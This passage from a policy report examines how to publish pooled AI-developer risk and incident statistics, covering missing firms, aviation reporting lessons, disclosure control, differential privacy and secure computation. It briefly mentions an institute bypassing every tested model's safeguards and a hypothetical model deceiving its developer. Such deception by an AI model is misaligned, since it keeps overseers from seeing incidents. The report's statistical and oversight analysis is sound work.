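| Statistic (own arithmetic) | Five firms | Lowest for six | Highest for six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 40 | 33.3 | 50 |
| Median | 40 | 35 | 45 |
| Share of firms above 55 | 20% | 17% | 33% |
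| Maximum | 60 | 60 | 100 |

The mean and median still describe a typical firm fairly well. The maximum could be anywhere from 60 to the top of the scale, and if the missing firm builds the most capable models, its score probably matters most. The publisher can report that the highest risk is at least 60, but it has no evidence that the frontier is safer than that.

The leading developer could have the best safeguards, so the assumption that it is at least as risky as the others needs to be justified. If the assumption were true, the leading developer's score would be 60 or more, the six-firm average would be between 43.3 and 50, and the printed average of 40 would be too low.

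If the figure weights firms by use, a missing leader widens the range further. If that firm had 40% of all agent-hours and the other firms' weighted average were again 40, the overall weighted average could be anywhere between 24 and 64 (own arithmetic). For incident rates, the method gives only a lower limit because a rate has no fixed maximum, so the publisher should state the rate at which the missing firm would cancel the trend.

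A report should therefore state whether any missing firm is a frontier developer, even if it can't name the firm.

### Why the FAA warns against reading trends from incident reports

Sometimes a publisher cannot correct for changes in who reports and can only warn readers. The US Aviation Safety Reporting System, run by NASA and funded by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), has collected confidential reports since 1976 from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others about incidents they saw or were involved in. Reporting is voluntary, and people who report within 10 days can escape penalties for some unintentional violations. The FAA states that information from the system "should not generally be used to determine distributions or trends". Some people in aviation have never heard of the system, different groups have different reasons to report, and nobody knows how many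 similar events go unreported.

The yearly totals in NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* show why the warning is sensible. The system received 107,879 reports in 2019, 65,656 in 2020 and 106,087 in 2023. The pandemic had grounded much of the world's air traffic in 2020, so the 39% fall and later 62% rise (own arithmetic) are poor measures of safety. Reports have also grown about 22-fold, from about 400 a month in the system's early days to 8,841 a month in 2023, but few people would conclude that the danger of flying has grown as much.

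Reports go through a further selection before they enter the public database, and less than 20% are included, according to FAA's *Business Rules*. NASA's analysts choose which reports need detailed study, and they combine several reports of the same event into one record. A change in what analysts find interesting could therefore alter a count from the database. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* also warns that NASA does not verify the reports.

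NASA removes the details that identify people and destroys the original reports once it has processed them, so no one can check afterwards whether the same airlines' crews reported in both years, or correct the trend with a matched comparison. This protects the people who report. The operators of an AI scheme who wanted similar protection would have to calculate matched comparisons before destroying the names, or keep a coded identifier for each developer.

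The system is still useful. By the end of 2023, NASA had sent out 7,436 safety alerts based on reports to the system, about problems such as confusing taxiway markings and errors in charts. A confidential AI reporting scheme could produce similar alerts even if its yearly count of reports were meaningless.

Adding a denominator would help only if the denominator is accurate. The National Academies' *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) treats fatal accidents per unit of air travel as the most important measure of aviation safety. The NASA project it assessed surveyed pilots about safety events and how much they flew. The committee found that, for both events and flying hours, a significant proportion of the non-zero answers were implausible. Developers' figures for agent-hours would need similar checks.

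### The minimum that a pooled report should publish

Readers could interpret the trend in a pooled AI risk report if it contained the following facts.

| Fact to publish | Error it guards against |
|---|---|
| Number of developers that reported, joined, left, merged or failed to report | Mistaking a change in the contributor set for a change in risk |
| Shares of exposure run by entrants and leavers | Ignoring a large newcomer, or worrying about a tiny one |
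| Total exposure, in a unit that every developer measures the same way | Mistaking growth in use for growth in danger |
| Change at continuing firms, with fixed weights | Missing a rise because use has shifted to safer firms |
| Date of each change in definition, with one round counted both ways | Mistaking a new rule for a new trend |
| Changes in monitoring, with incidents split by severity and by who found them | Mistaking better detection for worse safety, or poorer detection for progress |
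| Number of separate incidents, dated by when they happened, with earlier figures revised | Counting duplicates, or seeing a false fall because recent reports are late |
| Lowest and highest values that the missing firms' data could produce | Assuming that missing firms are average |
| Whether a frontier developer is missing, and the trend for a fixed group of leading developers | Assuming that risk at the frontier follows the average |

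Most publishers already have the dates and definitions. Exposure data is harder to obtain because developers have to measure it and agree to share it. Without exposure data, California's Office of Emergency Services couldn't hold the weights constant or report entrants' shares of use, but it could still publish a matched count that includes only developers the law covered in both years.

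## How far does confidentiality limit what can be published?

Facts that readers need to interpret a trend can also reveal one developer's result. Suppose a publisher reports that six firms have an average risk score of 11, and that the five continuing firms average 12.6. The six scores add up to 6 × 11 = 66 and the five to 5 × 12.6 = 63, so the one new firm scored 3. Anyone who knows which firm joined can work out its score, even though the publisher named no firms.

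*Disclosure control* means the rules a statistical body applies so that its published figures do not reveal any single contributor's value. Statistical offices use these rules mostly for business surveys, where one or two companies can account for most of an industry's sales.

### How subtraction reveals a firm

Replacing the second average with a percentage doesn't hide the entrant's score if no firm has left. Suppose the five firms averaged 10.5 in the first round, and the publisher says only that scores at continuing firms rose by 20%. Readers can multiply 10.5 by 1.2 to get 12.6, then subtract as before. Rounding the two averages to 11 and 13 helps a little, because the entrant's score could then be anything from 0 to 6.5 (own arithmetic), but readers still learn that it was far below the average.

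A new edition can also reveal an old score. Suppose six firms averaged 12 in the first round and one of them then left. If the next year's matched comparison gives the other five firms' first-round average as 10, the firm that left must have scored 72 − 50 = 22. Nobody could have worked this out when the first edition appeared, and the publisher can't take that edition back, so it has to check each new figure against everything it has already published.

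Contributors can learn more from a published total than other readers can, because each can subtract its own count. If only two developers report, each can calculate the other's count exactly. When developers publish their own counts, other readers can subtract those too. Suppose four developers have 60, 25, 6 and 3 incidents, and the publisher releases the total of 94. Once three of them have published their counts, anyone can calculate the fourth.

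Some figures reveal every contributor's answer without any subtraction. A count of zero means no firm reported an incident, and a share of 100% means every firm meets the condition. The UK AI Security Institute found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested, so anyone who knows it tested a particular model also knows the result. The institute's charts place unlabelled models at their release dates, which readers could compare with companies' announcements to try to identify the models.

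### Three rules from official handbooks

Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2024), in *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control*, a manual that grew out of cooperation between European statistical offices, explain how to decide whether a total is safe to publish. Their chapter *Magnitude tabular data* gives three main rules. If X is the total and x₁ and x₂ are the two largest contributions, the total is unsafe when:

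- fewer than a set number of firms contribute, usually three (the minimum frequency rule);
- the n largest contributions add up to more than k% of the total (the (n,k) dominance rule);
- the total minus the two largest contributions is less than p% of the largest, or X − x₁ − x₂ < (p/100) × x₁ (the p% rule).

A minimum of three firms prevents one firm from working out another's exact value by subtracting its own from the total. The other two rules guard against close estimates. The second-largest firm can estimate the largest firm's value most closely, because it can subtract its own large contribution from the total. In the four-firm example, the firm with 25 incidents can calculate that the largest had at most 94 − 25 = 69, which is only 15% above the true number of 60.

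Agencies set different thresholds. In *CSO Best Practice for Statistical Disclosure Control of Tabular Data*, a guide for Ireland's Central Statistics Office, Linehan and Dineen describe (2,80) as a common form of the dominance rule and note that business statisticians often cite a minimum of five contributors. According to *Disclosure Limitation Methodology* (1994), the US Department of Agriculture's Economic Research Service required at least three observations. It also required each respondent to hold less than 60% of the total, unless that respondent gave written permission.

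| Rule (own arithmetic) | Counts of 60, 25, 6 and 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 contributors | 4 | publish |
| At least 5 contributors | 4 | suppress |
| Largest firm below 60% | 64% | suppress without its permission |
| Top two at most 80% | 90% | suppress |
| p% rule with p = 25 | 9 is less than 15 | suppress |
| p% rule with p = 10 | 9 is more than 6 | publish |

Most of these settings would suppress the total. Linehan and Dineen reach the same result in a similar example where two companies have 91% of the revenue. The publisher could print 94 only with a low minimum or a lenient p.

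The European handbook says agencies must keep the values of k and p secret. If the second-largest firm knew that the total had passed the p% rule with p = 10, it would know that 69 is at least 1.1 times the largest firm's count, so that count could be at most 62.7. Its estimate would then be 5% too high instead of 15% (own arithmetic). A publisher that follows this advice cannot fully explain to readers why it withheld a figure.

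### What the rules mean for a few frontier developers

Having few developers limits publication less than having one developer with most of the incidents. Suppose the four firms had 30, 25, 20 and 19 incidents, again totalling 94. The top two would hold 59% of the total, and the second firm's estimate of the largest firm's count would be 69, more than twice the true figure. Every rule in the table except the minimum of five would allow publication.

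If those counts were from the first year and the counts of 60, 25, 6 and 3 from the second, a publisher using the (2,80) rule would print the total of 94 in the first year but have to withhold it in the second, when the largest firm's incidents doubled. Printing the second year's total would not have revealed the doubling either, because it was also 94.

Breaking the trend into parts requires more developers than publishing one pooled figure. If each group must have at least three developers, a publisher needs at least nine across two rounds to give separate figures for continuing developers, entrants and leavers. The Foundation Model Transparency Index had nine continuing developers, four entrants and five leavers, so it would have met this minimum, but a scheme with six developers across both rounds could not.

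Withholding only the entrant's figure doesn't protect it, because readers can subtract the other figures from the total. The publisher also has to withhold a second figure, a practice statisticians call *secondary suppression*. In the six-firm example, it can publish the second-round average for all six firms or for the five continuing firms, but not both. The six-firm average rises 5%, from 10.5 to 11, while the continuing firms' average rises 20%.

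### Adding random noise

*Differential privacy* protects contributors by adding random noise to a result before publication. A number called ε (epsilon) sets how strong the protection is. Changing one firm's data can multiply the probability of any published result by at most e^ε, about 2.7 when ε = 1. A smaller ε gives more protection but requires more noise.

For an average on a scale from 0 to 100, the calculation has two steps. One firm can move the average of five firms by at most 100/5 = 20 points. The standard method divides this number by ε and draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, a symmetrical distribution with a sharp peak at zero, whose scale is the result:

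scale = 100 / (5 × 1) = 20

The average size of the error is then 20 points, too large to detect any but the most extreme trends. If the true average rose by 10 points between two rounds, the published figures would show a fall 38% of the time (own arithmetic). Using ε = 1 in both rounds also weakens the protection for firms that report twice, because the two values of ε add up. Reducing the scale of the noise to 1 point would require 100 firms at ε = 1, or ε = 20 with five firms. At ε = 20, one firm's data could multiply the probability of a result by up to about 485 million, so the guarantee would offer almost no protection.

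The US Census Bureau uses differential privacy, but it has data on millions of people. NIST, the US standards institute, finalised guidelines on the method in March 2025. Gary Howarth, who co-wrote them, warned that small groups tend to stand out and may need more noise. Incident rates are even harder to protect because they have no natural maximum, so the publisher would have to set one before calculating the noise.

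Adding noise makes the published figures less accurate. When firms send their true scores to the publisher, they still have to trust it to keep the scores secret, and readers have to trust that it added the noise correctly.

### Computing on encrypted data

Firms may be unwilling to hand their records to anyone. MIT researchers ran into this problem when they wanted to measure companies' losses from cyberattacks. Help Net Security's *Which cybersecurity failures cost companies the most* reports that companies often refused to join schemes in which a trusted third party would add up the losses, because that party could be hacked or release the data by accident.

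*Secure multi-party computation* lets firms calculate a joint result without showing anyone their inputs. In a simple version, each firm splits its incident count into random numbers that add up to the count, keeps one and sends one to each of the others. Every firm then adds up the numbers it holds and announces its sum. The announced sums add up to the true total, although no firm has seen another's count.

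The MIT system, SCRAM, uses encryption to do something similar. It calculates on data it cannot read, and each participant must help to unlock the result. According to MIT News' *Helping companies prioritize cybersecurity investments*, the researchers used it to identify the security failures with the largest combined losses, such as failures to stop malware.

However, the output can still reveal confidential information even when the inputs are hidden. If the four firms used such a system to calculate their total of 94, the second-largest could still subtract its own 25 incidents to get the other three firms' total of 69. In an MIT thesis on SCRAM, Magrefty (2024) showed that SCRAM's combined results can reveal sensitive information about individual participants. He also found existing privacy methods inadequate for small datasets and proposed two new ones.

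One of Magrefty's methods turns numbers into yes-or-no questions and uses *randomised response*, in which participants sometimes give a random answer. His other method groups similar values and reports a summary of each group. Both methods have problems when there are very few firms. In the basic form of randomised response, a firm tosses a coin, answers truthfully if it lands heads, and otherwise lets a second toss decide the answer. With five firms, an estimate of how many have a true answer of yes would typically be off by about two (own arithmetic). He designed his version to keep the data more useful. Grouping works poorly for counts of 60, 25, 6 and 3, because no other firm's count is close to the largest.

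Secure computation reduces the need to trust a central body, but readers still have to trust the firms, since encryption does not prevent a firm from entering a false number. If every participant must help decrypt the result, as in SCRAM, a firm that expects bad news can also block the result by refusing to help.

### Delay, bands and consent

Delayed release suits details that are sensitive only for a time, such as some of the trade secrets and security details that California's Office must leave out. But the figures are out of date when they appear. At the pace that the UK AI Security Institute estimated in February 2026, the length of cyber task that models can complete would grow almost sixfold during a one-year delay. Subtraction would also work as well on old figures as on new ones. Firms have to trust the publisher to keep their data safe until release, and readers have to trust it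 to publish on the promised date.

Publishing averages as bands hides the exact values. If a publisher says only that both averages in the six-firm example lie between 10 and 15, the entrant could have scored anything from 0 to 40 (own arithmetic). But the bands also hide the rise from 10.5 to 12.6, while a rise from 14.9 to 15.1 would look like a jump to the next band. The publisher has to set the bands before it sees the data, or readers may suspect that it chose them to hide a change.

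Consent can allow more figures to be published without loss of accuracy. If the firm with 60 incidents agrees to the risk of exposure, the p% rule only has to protect the other three. The largest firm can then make the best estimate of the second-largest firm's count, by subtracting its own 60 incidents from the total of 94 to get 34. This is 36% above the true 25, so the total passes with p = 25. It still fails the (2,80) rule, which Hundepool and colleagues think tends to suppress more than necessary.

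Developers will probably agree to publication more readily after a good year, so asking for consent each round could bias which figures appear. A publisher could avoid this by asking in advance for permission that covers several rounds.

European trade statistics keep a company's data confidential only if the company asks. The usual confidentiality rules would have hidden a very large proportion of the detailed trade tables, and for a long time this exception drew no serious complaints. A publisher of AI risk statistics could do the same, publishing figures unless a developer objected. Readers would need to know how many developers had objected, because those with worsening records would have the most reason to do so.

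### An independent reviewer

A reviewer who sees every developer's data could calculate the matched comparison and publish only whether the rate at continuing firms rose or fell. The next table shows how much various statements reveal in the six-firm example, assuming the publisher also prints the overall averages of 10.5 and 11.

| Statement about the five continuing firms (own arithmetic) | What readers can infer about the entrant |
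|---|---|
| None | its score was between 0 and 66 |
| "The average rose" | its score was below 13.5 |
| "The average rose by more than 10%" | its score was below 8.25 |
| "The average rose by 20%" | its score was 3 |

The first statement about a rise reveals little confidential information. If the five firms' average rose above 10.5, their scores total more than 52.5, so the entrant has less than 13.5 of the 66 points. Readers learn that the existing firms' average got worse, which the small change in the pooled average from 10.5 to 11 does not show by itself.

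Readers do not learn the size of the change, because the reviewer gives the same answer for a 1% rise as for a doubling. The average can also fall while the leading developer gets worse, so the reviewer should answer a separate question about a fixed group of frontier developers. If that group has only two firms and the reviewer reports a rise, a firm whose own rate fell can infer that the other's rose. The more questions the reviewer answers, the more readers can infer by combining the answers.

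This method needs the most trust in one person or body. Developers must trust the reviewer not to leak their records, and the public must accept a conclusion it cannot check. A second reviewer could repeat the calculation from the same records. The reviewer should also commit in advance to publishing a statement in every round, using a fixed question and method, so nobody can suppress an unwelcome answer.

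A reviewer should check each firm's records as carefully as the arithmetic, because a spreadsheet alone doesn't show whether incidents fell or the firm stopped looking for them. Access to monitoring logs and staff would make the reviewer's statement more credible, but would also expose the reviewer to more of the firm's secrets.

### Does naming firms reduce reporting?

The main argument for anonymity is that exposure makes people report less. In 1997, Denmark's freedom of information act forced its aviation authority to reveal what incident reports contained. By 1998, the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level, according to a presentation by the Civil Aviation Administration, Denmark (2007). Accident investigators also stopped giving the authority supplementary information.

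Denmark changed its law in 2001 to make flight safety reporting compulsory but confidential. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* notes that breaching this confidentiality is an offence. The authority could still inform the public. A conference paper from ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, describes yearly summaries and analysis of the reports, and the actions taken in response.

Dekker and Laursen report that systems that moved to confidentiality generally received many more reports, while threats of exposure led to steep drops. But confidentiality often comes with protection from punishment, as it did in Denmark, so the two effects are hard to separate. Fear of punishment can reduce reporting even when the rules on publication stay the same. Moxon, writing for the aviation news site FlightGlobal, says reports from Dutch air traffic controllers fell by half after prosecutors brought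 a case over a near-collision at Amsterdam's airport. The court found three controllers partly to blame but did not punish them.

Hospitals provide evidence about organisations, although most of it concerns what people say they would do. A survey of hospital leaders in six US states received 203 responses from 320 hospitals. According to *Survey reveals that hospital leaders are concerned*, a summary by the US health research agency AHRQ, nearly 70% thought a compulsory system without confidentiality would discourage staff from reporting incidents even inside their own hospital. More than 80% wanted the names of both hospitals and staff kept confidential. Relias Media's *Mandatory error reporting systems concern hospitals* adds that leaders in states with confidential systems said they were more likely to report certain incidents.

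In the same survey, however, leaders in states that already disclosed reports were more willing to have their hospitals named, perhaps because disclosure had proved less harmful than they had feared. Over 90% of all respondents said they would report serious injuries to the state, but far fewer said they would report moderate or minor ones. If AI developers behave similarly, naming them would mainly reduce reports of near misses and minor failures.

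Money can also make hospitals more or less willing to report infections. In *Challenges of and corrective recommendations for healthcare-associated infection's case findings and reporting*, an interview study in Iran, some participants said hospitals were reluctant to report infections because a bad reputation could drive patients away. Yet nearly half said that recent national policies had given hospitals an incentive to report them.

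Supporters of naming organizations in published data cite US workplace injury reporting. The Department of Labor adopted a rule to create a public dataset of injuries at individual employers, partly so that employers could compare their safety with industry leaders'. The rule also protects workers who report injuries from retaliation. In an American Public Health Association news release, researchers argue that publicity encourages prevention even without inspections, which they call a "spotlight effect". They also want the regulator to fine employers that under-report.

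A legal duty to report did not ensure complete data. Truthout's *Roughly half of workplaces have failed to file required injury and illness* describes an analysis of about 60,000 company names in the 2016 records. McDonald's and The Home Depot seemed to be missing. GAO, the US government's audit office, found that the regulator cited 255 employers for failing to report between December 2017 and September 2019, but did not know how much its efforts had improved reporting. These gaps do not prove that publicity discouraged employers from filing, because nobody knows how many more would have filed if promised confidentiality.

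There is even less evidence from AI. Participation in the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell sharply in 2025, but the index named every company in earlier rounds too, so naming alone cannot explain the fall.

### Is anonymity worth its cost?

The argument for anonymity is strongest for events that outsiders would never discover. If a model deceives its developer inside the company's own systems, the public may learn of it only if the developer chooses to disclose it. A compulsory scheme does not remove this problem. The European handbook warns that a firm afraid of exposure may refuse to answer a voluntary survey or give inaccurate information in a compulsory one. A developer could also look less carefully for incidents without breaking any rule on reporting those it finds.

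The argument for confidentiality is weaker for serious events that affect others. The Hugging Face attack became public because it had a victim, so leaving the developer's name out of a yearly total would have protected nobody. When names are withheld, rivals and journalists can often still guess which of the few leading companies is behind an unusual figure, but the public loses the company-level data it needs to see whether frontier AI is becoming more dangerous.

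The two losses also affect trends differently. Pooling can distort the trend in every round. If naming developers halved the share of incidents they report, the count would drop misleadingly in the first year. Later trends would still be accurate if the share then stayed constant, and readers could see them for each firm. But the share would probably not stay constant, since a developer with more incidents has more reason to report fewer of them. Other developers also cannot learn from near misses that nobody reports, even if the trend is accurate.

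Serious incidents and near misses could therefore have different rules. A publisher could name the developers in serious incidents once disclosure no longer endangers security, because victims often know about these events and most hospital leaders said they would report similar ones anyway. It could keep reports of near misses confidential and have an independent reviewer state whether they became more frequent at continuing firms. This would require a definition of "serious" that developers cannot easily interpret in their own favour, since they would be named only if their incidents met it.
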